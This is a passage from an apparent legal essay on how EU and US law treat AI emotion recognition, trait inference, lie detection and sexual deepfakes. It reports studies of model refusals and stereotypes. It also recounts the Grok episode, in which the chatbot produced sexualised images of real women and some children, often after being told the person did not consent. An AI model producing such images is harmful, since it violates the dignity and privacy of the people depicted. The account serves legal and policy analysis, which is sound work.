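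The Commission accepts emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or improves access for blind and deaf people. A blind manager might use a general assistant to learn whether the people in a meeting look puzzled. It is unclear whether the assistant would need a CE mark for this. Requiring one would make little sense, since the manager isn't seeking treatment, only information that sighted colleagues already have.

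Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer may monitor boredom or stress if a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, for example around heavy machinery or hazardous chemicals. The monitoring must be strictly necessary, and the employer can't reuse the results to assess performance.

Some safety systems don't need the exception, because the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions. A camera that detects only a driver's drowsiness would therefore fall outside the ban. Marassi notes that the Act doesn't classify stress, but infers from the Commission's refusal to allow general stress monitoring that the Commission counts it as an emotion. If so, a camera that detects stress would need the exception. An assistant asked whether a driver looks fit to work might consider both drowsiness and stress.

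### What a face can show

Recital 44 describes emotion inference as having limited reliability, specificity and generalisability. Reliability is limited because angry people don't always scowl, and specificity is limited because people also scowl when they concentrate or look into the sun. Generalisability is limited because the way people express an emotion varies across cultures and situations.

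Much of this technology is based on an older theory that a few basic emotions have universal facial expressions. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, trace the theory to the psychologist Paul Ekman and note that researchers have long disputed it. Most systems still use its categories of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, or variations on them. According to the more recent evidence summarised in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, facial movements sometimes vary with emotions, but no particular expression reliably indicates one emotion in every context.

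This doubt also makes models hard to test. A test needs correct answers, but a photograph doesn't record what the person felt. Researchers can ask actors to pose an emotion or ask onlookers to name one. A model that scores well on such pictures has learned to match what the actors posed or the onlookers named, and it may repeat their mistakes. High scores would therefore not show that the model can correctly identify how Nora felt.

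Data other than images of faces can also reveal something about mood. *Governing Mental-State Inference* cites work by Balliu and colleagues, who used data that smartphones collected in the background to predict how the severity of each person's depression changed over time. Some of that data may have little to do with the body. A ban limited to biometric data would be harder to apply to an employer who used such data, although the employer's predictions might be better than ones based on a photograph.

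The weak science behind emotion inference is a reason to regulate it, because a wrong inference can still do harm if the person who receives it acts on it. If the assistant calls Nora unstable because she frowns when she thinks, the employer may reject her just as if that were true. She will probably never learn the reason, so she can't correct the mistake. If many employers use the same model, she could face the same mistake at each of them.

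### Sorting people by their biometric data

Point (g) matches its definition. It bans using biometric categorisation systems to sort individuals "based on their biometric data" into the sensitive groups it lists. Unlike point (f), it applies in any setting, so it covers landlords and shops as well as employers.

Suppose the employer now asks the assistant whether Nora is gay. The ban applies if the assistant answers from her video or voice, but not if it answers from her essays, however accurate the answer is. If the model receives all of these at once, it again mixes the two kinds of data, and the employer should assume that the ban covers the whole inference.

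Photographs raise a difficulty the interview did not, because a single picture contains both biometric and other clues. The European Commission excludes categorisation by clothing and accessories, such as headscarves and crosses, from the ban, but its examples of banned systems include one that claims to infer religion from tattoos or faces. So a model that infers Nora's religion from a cross on a chain would fall outside the ban, but one that infers it from a cross tattooed on her wrist might not. If a model processes the whole picture, it is hard to tell which clue it used.

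The list of traits in point (g) includes race but not ethnic origin, age or gender. The European Commission's draft treats ethnic origin as a high-risk category, and the 2025 Guidelines accept sorting people by skin colour. Asking an assistant to state someone's race from a photograph could therefore be banned, while asking for their ethnic origin could be high-risk and asking for their skin colour could be neither, although the model might give much the same answer each time.

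Article 3(40) excludes a system from the definition of biometric categorisation if the categorisation is ancillary to another commercial service and "strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The European Commission's examples are filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own faces and filters that let social network users change their pictures. A platform that inferred users' political views from their photographs to target advertising would not qualify, because it could show advertisements without inferring their views.

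The provider of a general assistant might argue that guessing at traits is ancillary in this sense, because the ability comes with the model and the provider can't easily remove it without making the model worse at describing people. But the exception concerns the act of categorising someone, not the ability to do so. An assistant can describe or edit Nora's photograph without guessing her religion, so the guess isn't strictly necessary. The definition of emotion recognition has no such exception.

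Point (g) also does not prohibit labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may therefore use a general model to label face photographs by race to check that a training set represents different groups. This exception is useful, but it means that a prohibited use and a permitted use can both involve asking the same model the same question.

### What ordinary posts and pictures reveal

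Researchers had shown by 2024 that general models could infer private traits, first from text (Staab and colleagues, 2023) and then from photographs (Tömekçe and colleagues, 2024). *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) summarises this work, reporting that language models can deduce such traits from indirect clues instead of recalling them from training data, and that vision-language models can infer traits such as income and lifestyle from seemingly harmless pictures.

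Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats from their writing on other subjects. They used posts by 3,511 members of the site Debate.org who had stated their party, and by about 2,000 Reddit users whom they classified by their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They scored the models with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of people it assigns to that group who belong there. Random guessing would score 0.5.

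GPT-4o scored 0.606 when it judged Reddit users' politics from their comments in a single non-political forum. When the researchers combined the guesses it had rated most confident for each user, it scored 0.799 on Reddit and 0.685 on Debate.org. Posts about politics gave scores of 0.829 and 0.750, so avoiding the subject did very little to protect Reddit users. The model drew on topics that have become political, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift. The Reddit result probably overstates what a model can do with an average person, because the researchers chose users who were popular with fellow partisans. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

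Much simpler software can find some of these signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers on them. The classifiers often beat a naive guess at the writer's gender, country or personality type, depending on the subject of the comments. So even if chatbots refuse to infer traits from text, a determined company can still do it by collecting examples and training a classifier, although a general model would save it that work.

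*MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 kinds of private information and found that the risk came more from reasoning than from perception. It suggests that the main danger with images is that models can combine clues. A model might connect a badge in one picture with a street in another and a clinic letter in a third. Point (g) doesn't apply to this kind of inference if none of the clues comes from the person's body.

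Models are more cautious about inferring sexual orientation, at least when users ask directly. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed 150 computer-generated faces to two image models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI. Both consistently refused to say whether a person was gay. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time.

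The same models refused far less often when asked to make a face look gay or straight. Google's refused about 0.1% of such requests or fewer, and OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the set of faces. Datta and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, which were right 83% to 88% of the time. The classifiers did no better than chance when both groups of pictures came from the same instruction. The models had evidently learned consistent stereotypes, which remained even when refusals hid them.

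The faces in this experiment were invented, so no answer about their sexual orientation could be right or wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone can detect sexual orientation from a face. Earlier studies claimed some success with real photographs, but critics replied that the software was probably detecting how people choose to present themselves, not their biology. Redrawing an invented face doesn't breach point (g), because it doesn't assign a real person to a group.

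Even a fairly accurate model would make many mistakes about uncommon traits. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have a certain trait, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. It finds 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 190 of the other 950, so more than four in five of the people it flags don't have the trait. According to Datta and colleagues, 66 countries criminalise same-sex sexual activity, so in some places a false label could put someone in serious danger.

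### Sensitive data by deduction

Data protection law covers some of the inferences that the AI Act leaves out. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The prohibition applies whether the data came from a face or an essay.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in case C-184/20 that Article 9 of the GDPR also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it, so the Court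 held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

Two later rulings make this protection more useful against guesses by AI, because they prevent a company from escaping Article 9 by pointing out that its model is often wrong. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* in 2023, the Court held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* in 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

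If the employer asks an assistant to infer from Nora's posts whether she belongs to a union, point (g) doesn't apply, but Article 9 very probably does. The employer would then need an exception and would struggle to find one. Consent is one exception, but applicants are rarely free to refuse it. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public, but Nora has made public only her posts, and her union membership would be inferred from them.

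The GDPR protects data about emotions less than data about beliefs or sexual orientation, because Article 9 doesn't list emotions. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that emotion data are never sensitive data under the GDPR, though the heart rate or skin measurements used to infer emotions may be health data. Faces and voices don't qualify as sensitive biometric data either, unless a company uses them to identify someone uniquely.

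| Inference about an applicant | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, from her face | Banned | Ordinary personal data |
| Anger, from her emails | Outside the emotion rules | Ordinary personal data |
| Political opinions, from her face | Banned | Sensitive data |
| Political opinions, from her posts | Outside point (g) | Sensitive data, following C-184/20 |

The word "never" may be too strong after C-184/20. A note that Nora was angry on Tuesday reveals little about her health, but a conclusion that she is emotionally unstable may suggest a mental illness. If it does, Article 9 could apply to every version of the employer's question, including the written one.

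The GDPR's ordinary rules can also be enough to stop emotion analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 decision against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. The Hungarian data protection authority treated the voice analysis as ordinary personal data, but still found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. It also held that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

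It is hard to know where indirect revelation ends under C-184/20. Deducing someone's orientation from a partner's name takes one obvious step, whereas guessing a vote from comments about science takes a statistical model. If Article 9 covers everything from which a good model could guess a person's politics, it covers most of what people write online, and a gardening forum would need an exception to store its members' comments. It would be more workable to apply Article 9 once someone runs the inference or uses its result. But the *Meta* ruling makes the company's aim irrelevant, and the Court has not yet decided whether a model's ability to make the inference matters when nobody has used it.

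## Detecting lies

An employer who has asked an assistant about Nora's temperament and politics may also want to know whether she lied about why she left her last job. The assistant can answer, but there is little evidence that its answer would be reliable. General-purpose models can match faces and work out where photographs were taken well enough to threaten privacy, but in most published tests they have judged honesty only slightly better than chance. Laws on lie detectors can still apply to these models.

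### How well models judge honesty

People are bad at detecting lies too. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of the experiments, people averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers at first trained language models specifically to detect lies. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues further trained FLAN-T5, a small open model, on true and invented opinions, memories and plans. When the training data included the kind of statement used in the test, the model outperformed earlier programs, the best of which had been right 71% of the time on the plans. The team reported no such success when they trained it on two kinds of statement and tested it on the third. In 2024, von Schenk and colleagues trained a classifier that was right about 67% of the time and offered its predictions to people judging the same statements. Only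 a minority asked for a prediction, but those who did consistently relied on it when deciding whom to accuse.

These were purpose-built lie detectors. Lie detection would be an unplanned capability only if it appeared without such training, and so far it barely has. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgements. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of statements true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true.

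*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found the same bias in four models given a simple instruction. The models generally did worse than classifiers trained for the task. One possible reason is that the models judged whether a statement was plausible, not whether the writer meant it. For example, praise for a friend the writer secretly dislikes is insincere but can still be plausible.

The bias can also reverse. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model's best result was 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends. It tended to judge those people truthful, but tended to judge people in videos of interrogations about cheating as lying. Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

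In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) then tested whether psychological theories of lying would help models detect lies. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 written statements, about half of them lies, from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating and opinions about friends. Each model judged every statement under each of seven theories, once with passages from the theory's main publications and once without. The models were right in 54.6% of the 39,200 judgements, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference to accuracy.

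The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but a large effect on how many statements the models classified as lies. The models classified 32% of statements as true when given the theory that liars avoid details anyone could check, and 88% when given the theory that people believe each other by default. An employer could therefore make an assistant classify many more statements as lies by rewording its instructions, without making it much better at detecting them.

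Markowitz and Levine describe a more favourable result from a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues. Models were right nearly 80% of the time on statements from real trials, but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The trials were public, so the models' training data may have included some of their outcomes.

These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models in the 2026 study. But if a short statement contains few signs of lying, even a much better model can't infer much from it. Markowitz and Levine note that the best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, and that their tests included neither. An assistant with web search can look for evidence, and might find, for example, that the firm Nora says she left in June had closed in March. General models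 will probably be most useful for catching lies when they check facts like this, rather than judge honesty from how someone talks.

### What 65% accuracy means when few people lie

Test samples often contain as many lies as truths, but real groups of applicants may contain far fewer liars. Suppose 2,000 applicants say whether an employer has ever dismissed them, and 100 of them lie. Suppose also that a detector correctly classifies 65% of the liars and 65% of the honest applicants, which is better than the general models' average.

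| | Flagged as lying | Judged honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 665 | 1,235 | 1,900 |
| Total | 730 | 1,270 | 2,000 |

The detector flags more than ten honest people for every liar it catches. A flag raises the chance that an applicant lied from 5% to only about 9%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when lies are rare, because a program that labeled everyone honest would be right 95% of the time without catching any liars.

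The general models in the 2026 study would do worse. They were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of statements true. If exactly half the statements were lies, the models flagged about 46% of the lies and 37% of the truths. At those rates, they would flag 46 liars and about 705 honest people among the 2,000 applicants. A flagged applicant would have about a 6% chance of having lied, compared with about 5% for an applicant picked at random.

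### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

In 1988 the US Congress banned most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that employees or applicants take a lie detector test, and from using the results of one. Its definition of a lie detector, in GovInfo's *§ 2001. Definitions*, lists the polygraph, the deceptograph, the voice stress analyser, the psychological stress evaluator and "any other similar device". The definition applies only if someone uses the device or its results "for the purpose of rendering a diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty.

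Suppose the employer pastes a transcript of Nora's interview into a chatbot and asks whether she lied. The employer clearly has the required purpose, even if the provider sells the chatbot for office work, because the definition depends on how someone uses the device or its results. But the chatbot must also be a "similar device".

The named devices measure physical signs of stress. A polygraph, for example, records changes in the heart and blood vessels, breathing and the skin's electrical activity. A chatbot reading a transcript measures no physical signs. The Labor Department's regulations also exclude written and oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". An ordinary interview isn't an honesty test, but software that scores a person's words is more like a machine-scored test than a polygraph. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot's analysis of a transcript.

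A voice recording is more likely to be covered. Under the regulations, any system that uses voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector, "whether or not an opinion on honesty or dishonesty is specifically rendered". If the employer gives the recording to an assistant and gets back a comment that Nora sounds strained, the employer may have used a lie detector without asking about honesty. The employer could reply that voice stress analysis is a particular technique, and that a general model that happens to detect a tremor isn't using it. The regulations date from 1991 and don't address this argument.

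In April 2024 the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division applied the Act to AI in a bulletin, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman, 2024). The bulletin said that some AI tools use eye measurements, voice analysis, micro-expressions or other body movements to suggest that someone is lying. It said the Act would prohibit employers from using these tools, apart from limited exemptions, but didn't mention tools that analyse only text. The department had reportedly removed the bulletin from its website by February 2025 (Cooley, *Gone but Not Forgotten*, 2025), but the statute and regulations remain in force.

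The exemptions for particular industries and investigations wouldn't help an employer who wanted to use AI, because the regulations limit them to polygraph tests, even if another kind of lie detector is more accurate.

### CVS, JPMorgan and Amazon

Massachusetts has a broader ban. *Section 19B* covers tests that use any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" for the purpose of "purporting to assist in" detecting deception, verifying truthfulness or diagnosing honesty. A chatbot that reads Nora's transcript to judge her honesty fits this wording well. Employers must print a notice about the ban on every job application. Someone who wins a claim receives at least $500 for each violation.

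According to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), nobody tried to enforce the notice requirement for nearly 40 years, until April 2023. The best-known early suit was Brendan Baker's against the pharmacy chain CVS. Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) says he applied for a supply chain job in January 2021 and had to take a video interview through HireVue, an AI screening product.

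Baker claimed that HireVue sent applicants' videos to software from another company, Affectiva, which tracked expressions such as smirks, surprise and contempt. HireVue then used these and other signals to give each applicant an employability score. The interview questions could include "What does integrity mean to you?" Baker's best evidence was that HireVue had marketed video interviews as a way to help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". But the complaint didn't quote anyone at CVS as wanting to detect lies. It also drew on *The Modern Lie Detector* (Hinkle, 2021), an article on AI interview screening and the federal Act.

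Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can't Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024) reports that a federal court let all of Baker's claims go ahead in February 2024. CVS had asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice, and the ruling was mainly about whether Baker could sue over it. According to JD Supra's *Compliance Check*, the court held that he could, because without the notice he had lost the chance to make an informed choice about the interview.

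The parties told the court in July 2024 that they had settled. The filing gave no details of any payment or change in CVS's practices (HR Dive, 2024). The case therefore ended without a decision on whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector test.

A later case came closer to answering that question. Mozart Saint Cyr sued JPMorgan Chase over another HireVue interview, and Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie detector claim in October 2025. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that the complaint showed only that HireVue interviews "could constitute lie detector tests when used for that purpose". He added that an employer who gave applicants an IQ test because it believed people with certain IQs are deceitful would probably break the law, even if that belief was silly. Under this reasoning, a vendor's claims about what its product can do matter only as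 evidence of the employer's purpose.

Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* summarises the ruling as "Capability Is Not Enough". The law firm advises employers to record why they use each AI tool and to avoid vendors that advertise features such as "honesty scoring".

The judge also reasoned that HireVue interviews have many lawful uses, so an employer's use of one doesn't show its purpose. That reasoning protects an employer who uses a general-purpose chatbot even more, because subscribing to an assistant that also drafts letters doesn't suggest a wish to detect lies as strongly as buying a polygraph does. To show the employer's purpose, Nora would need to see what it typed into the chatbot. That would be better evidence than anything Baker had, but Nora would usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before she could demand it.

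Saint Cyr's case went to a federal appeals court. At a hearing in July 2026, the judges appeared to doubt that the tool was the kind of lie detector test the law bans, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*. They don't appear to have ruled by early December.

Two rulings from February 2026 are consistent with this focus on purpose. *AT&T Wins Toss of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (Manganis, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a suit arguing that telling applicants to answer an assessment honestly made it a lie detector test. Amazon must defend a similar claim, but it allegedly looked for dishonest answers rather than just asking for honest ones. *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon said it used its assessment to spot "suspicious behavior" such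 as plagiarism and fabrications.

The Amazon case may also matter for assistants that check facts. Under a literal reading of the law, using software to look up Nora's employment dates is a way of verifying truthfulness. A court is unlikely to adopt that reading, because it could also make an ordinary online reference check a lie detector test.

### Polygraphs in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if police or migration, asylum and border authorities are meant to use them as "polygraphs or similar tools", where other law permits such use. The Act has no general ban on lie detectors. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, but the final Act bans it only in workplaces and education.

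iBorderCtrl shows how easily these rules fit a purpose-built system. The EU spent about €4.5 million on this research project between 2016 and 2019, with trials planned for borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of deceit in small facial movements. In an early test with about 30 people, the software was right about 76% of the time. When a journalist from The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it judged four of 16 answers false. If a border authority bought such a system today, nobody could seriously deny that it was meant as a polygraph or similar tool.

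A general-purpose assistant can do much the same job as a dedicated lie detector, even if detecting lies is not its intended purpose. For example, a border officer could paste a traveller's answers into an office assistant and ask which are lies. Whether the law treats the assistant as a lie detector then depends on whether the provider ever offered it for such work, and most providers can exclude that use in their documents.

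If a provider does offer the assistant for this work, the fact that it reads only text matters less. Annex III refers to systems intended for use *as* polygraphs and doesn't list stress-measuring devices that a tool must resemble, which suggests that the function matters more than the method. A transcript reader sold to border guards to detect lies would therefore probably be high-risk, although the American Act probably wouldn't treat the same software, used in a job interview, as a lie detector.

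The polygraph entries don't cover private employers, so the relevant rule is the ban on inferring emotions at work. If an assistant concludes from Nora's video that she is lying because she looks nervous, it has inferred an emotion from biometric data, and the ban probably applies. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the assistant only labels her answer "deceptive". The Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers inferring intentions from biometric data, so the label might count if deceit is an intention.

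There is a good argument that detecting a lie counts as inferring an intention. People usually lie to make someone believe something false, so a finding that Nora lied is partly a finding about what she was trying to do. But "intention" often means a plan for the future. Annex III also lists polygraphs separately from emotion recognition, which suggests that legislators thought of them as different things.

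The separate entries are weak evidence, though. They can also cover tools that use no biometric data, so they would be useful even if every lie detector that reads faces were an emotion recognition system. Deceit should therefore count as an intention, at least where the system claims to detect an attempt to mislead and not just a false statement.

Even that may not bring a lie detector under the workplace ban, which covers intentions only if the European Commission's reading is correct. If a court rejected that reading, the ban wouldn't stop an employer in the EU from using a face-reading lie detector that infers no emotions. The employer would still have to follow data protection law and, from December 2027, the high-risk rules on evaluating job applicants. Most private employers in the United States probably couldn't use such a detector.

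### Tools that don't work

Face recognition and geolocation generally become more dangerous to privacy as they become more accurate. An inaccurate lie detector is also dangerous, because honest people can lose jobs or miss flights when it is wrong. The American laws apply whether or not the device works. Massachusetts covers tests that only purport to help detect lies. The federal regulations prohibit an employer from suggesting during an interview that it may use a polygraph, even if it doesn't intend to.

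A capability-based rule that gave the same protection would be hard to write. If the rule covered only systems that can tell lies from truths, a company could avoid it by proving that its product doesn't work. The 665 honest applicants flagged in the example would then have less protection from a bad detector than from a good one. If the rule covered any system that can produce a verdict on someone's honesty, it would treat every chatbot as a lie detector, including one that an employer used only to write letters.

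A rule based on claimed purpose avoids both problems. It applies when a vendor advertises lie detection or an employer asks for it, regardless of the product's accuracy. If models became good at detecting lies, though, the case for a ban would depend more on privacy and the employer's power than on mistakes.

A test based on a tool's claimed purpose works less well when the tool judges someone's honesty without being asked. A meeting assistant summarising Nora's interview might add that she "seemed evasive" about her last job, even though the vendor never advertised lie detection and the employer only wanted a summary. The American laws also cover the use of a device's results, so an employer who rejected Nora as dishonest because of that remark could still break the Massachusetts ban, and perhaps the federal one if the assistant had analysed her voice. But Nora would first have to find out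 about the remark, and then show that the employer had relied on it.

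## Sexual images of real people, and the EU ban of 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The rules on lie detectors depend mainly on what an employer or vendor wants a tool to do, but this ban also depends on what a system can do and how well its provider guards against misuse.

### From nudification apps to Grok

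The first tools of this kind had a single purpose. In 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude image of her. The developer withdrew it within days, but imitators soon offered the same thing through websites and phone apps, now known as nudification apps. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024 and said the sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

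Politicians are among the targets. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the female members. This category includes more than manipulated images, which were online for eight members, all women. For 22 members, a page linked to a nudification app next to their biography or portrait. Some of the other results were leftover search entries for images that may never have existed.

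A ban on products built and sold to make sexual images of real people would cover nudification apps, but it would probably miss Grok. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any picture on the network by instructing Grok. Many told it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the woman's own photograph.

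An image editor that can replace a coat with a raincoat can also replace it with a bikini, so this ability comes with general editing skill. But xAI had good reason to expect it, because its image generator had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual content since August 2025.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made on X in that period. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The estimate for children is the least certain because it is based on roughly 100 images in the sample. The campaign group included images of people in swimwear, and it couldn't tell who had consented or how revealing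 the original photographs were.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and each other. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in one round and 29 of 43 in a later one, often after the reporters had warned it that the person pictured didn't consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

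Regulators responded using laws on online platforms and personal data. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Ireland's data protection authority followed in February. The Digital Services Act allowed the Commission to ask whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network. But that law regulates online intermediaries, and a standalone image generator isn't obviously one. None of the AI Act's eight original bans fit well either.

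### How the ban got into the AI Act

The European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and postpone the high-risk rules. The proposal contained no ban on sexual images, but Spain proposed one in the negotiations between member states. Michael McNamara, the Irish member responsible for steering the amendments through the European Parliament, led the work on the ban there, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

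In their February 2026 comments, published in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), governments expressed more concern about timing and drafting than about the ban's aim. Finland didn't support adding new bans because they could delay the whole package until close to August, when the high-risk rules were due to begin. Belgium backed the aim but didn't want the ban to cause a delay, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers' view on including it. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law.

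Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable the generation" of such material, provided that careful drafting avoided unintended consequences. The drafting mattered because almost any good image editor enables someone to make these pictures if nothing stops them, so a ban in those words would have covered systems based on their capability alone. The final text adds conditions that Ireland's short description lacked.

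Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57. The package entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun, so Finland's concern about timing was justified. Slovenia's concern did not visibly narrow the text. According to the recitals, the same conduct may also be a crime, and member states must avoid punishing someone twice for it.

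### What the two bans cover

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It has no exception for consent and doesn't require an identifiable child, so wholly synthetic material can fall under it.

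Under Recital 12, a depiction is "realistic" if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible way, even if the scene is absurd. A believable nude image of a politician on Mars would count, but a cartoon would not. "Intimate parts" include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The recital excludes partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity.

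Because of that exclusion, the ban may not cover a large share of the Grok images that caused the outcry. Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, and an ordinary bikini picture reveals none of the listed parts. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images also can't be used to work out how many pictures would now be illegal to offer as a service. The GDPR and national laws on a person's image may still help women whose pictures the ban doesn't cover.

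Paragraph 1b excludes edits to existing intimate material that don't expose more of the person or change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening a picture or replacing its background.

Paragraph 1a then limits both bans. Supplying a system is prohibited if its intended purpose is to make such material. It is also prohibited if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

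A deployer's use of a system is prohibited only if the deployer uses it to make the material. An advertising agency that uses a badly guarded generator for pictures of shoes does not breach the ban, even if it gets a nude picture by accident. But a deployer who tricks a well-guarded system into making a nude picture does breach it, even though the system itself is lawful.

Most people who misuse these tools do so privately, where the Act's exclusion for personal use would normally apply. That exclusion doesn't cover criminal activity, so whether the ban applies may depend on national criminal law. An EU directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making an image without publishing it. The same private act could therefore fall under the AI Act's ban in one country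 but not in another.

### Proving that an outcome was foreseeable and unguarded

An authority can prove a nudification app's intended purpose from its name, advertisements and sample pictures, but needs more evidence for a general-purpose system.

| What an authority must show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The system's design, training, capabilities or functions lead to the outcome | A button for editing other people's photographs, or a setting for sexual content |
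| The outcome was reasonably foreseeable | Internal tests, earlier complaints, incidents with similar products |
| It is reproducible | Different testers getting such images repeatedly |
| It needs no significant technical modification | Tests on the product as supplied, or with only a setting changed |
| Reasonable and adequate safeguards are missing | Measured failure rates, comparison with competitors, ignored reports |

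Foreseeability should now be easy to prove for any system that edits photographs of people. After Grok, a provider can't plausibly say it never expected users to try to make sexual images of real people. The test doesn't require that the provider wanted the ability or trained for it, so it is well suited to unplanned capabilities.

The requirement that an outcome be "reproducible" protects providers from liability for a single freak result. The law sets no failure rate at which an outcome becomes reproducible. A banned image is plainly reproducible if one request in three produces it, but probably not if one researcher obtained it once after a week of trying. If that researcher publishes the prompt and it works for everyone, the outcome becomes reproducible, even though nobody has changed the system.

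The phrase about technical modification separates what the provider supplied from what someone else made of it. A cleverly worded request does not modify the model, and under recital 12, providers should allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. Retraining a model on thousands of new pictures is surely a significant modification. Many people adapt open image models by adding a small file that someone else has already trained, which falls between these two cases.

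In most cases, the main dispute will probably be over safeguards. Under recital 12, they must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider whose filter is as good as its competitors' may therefore still fail if all of them let too much through. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028.

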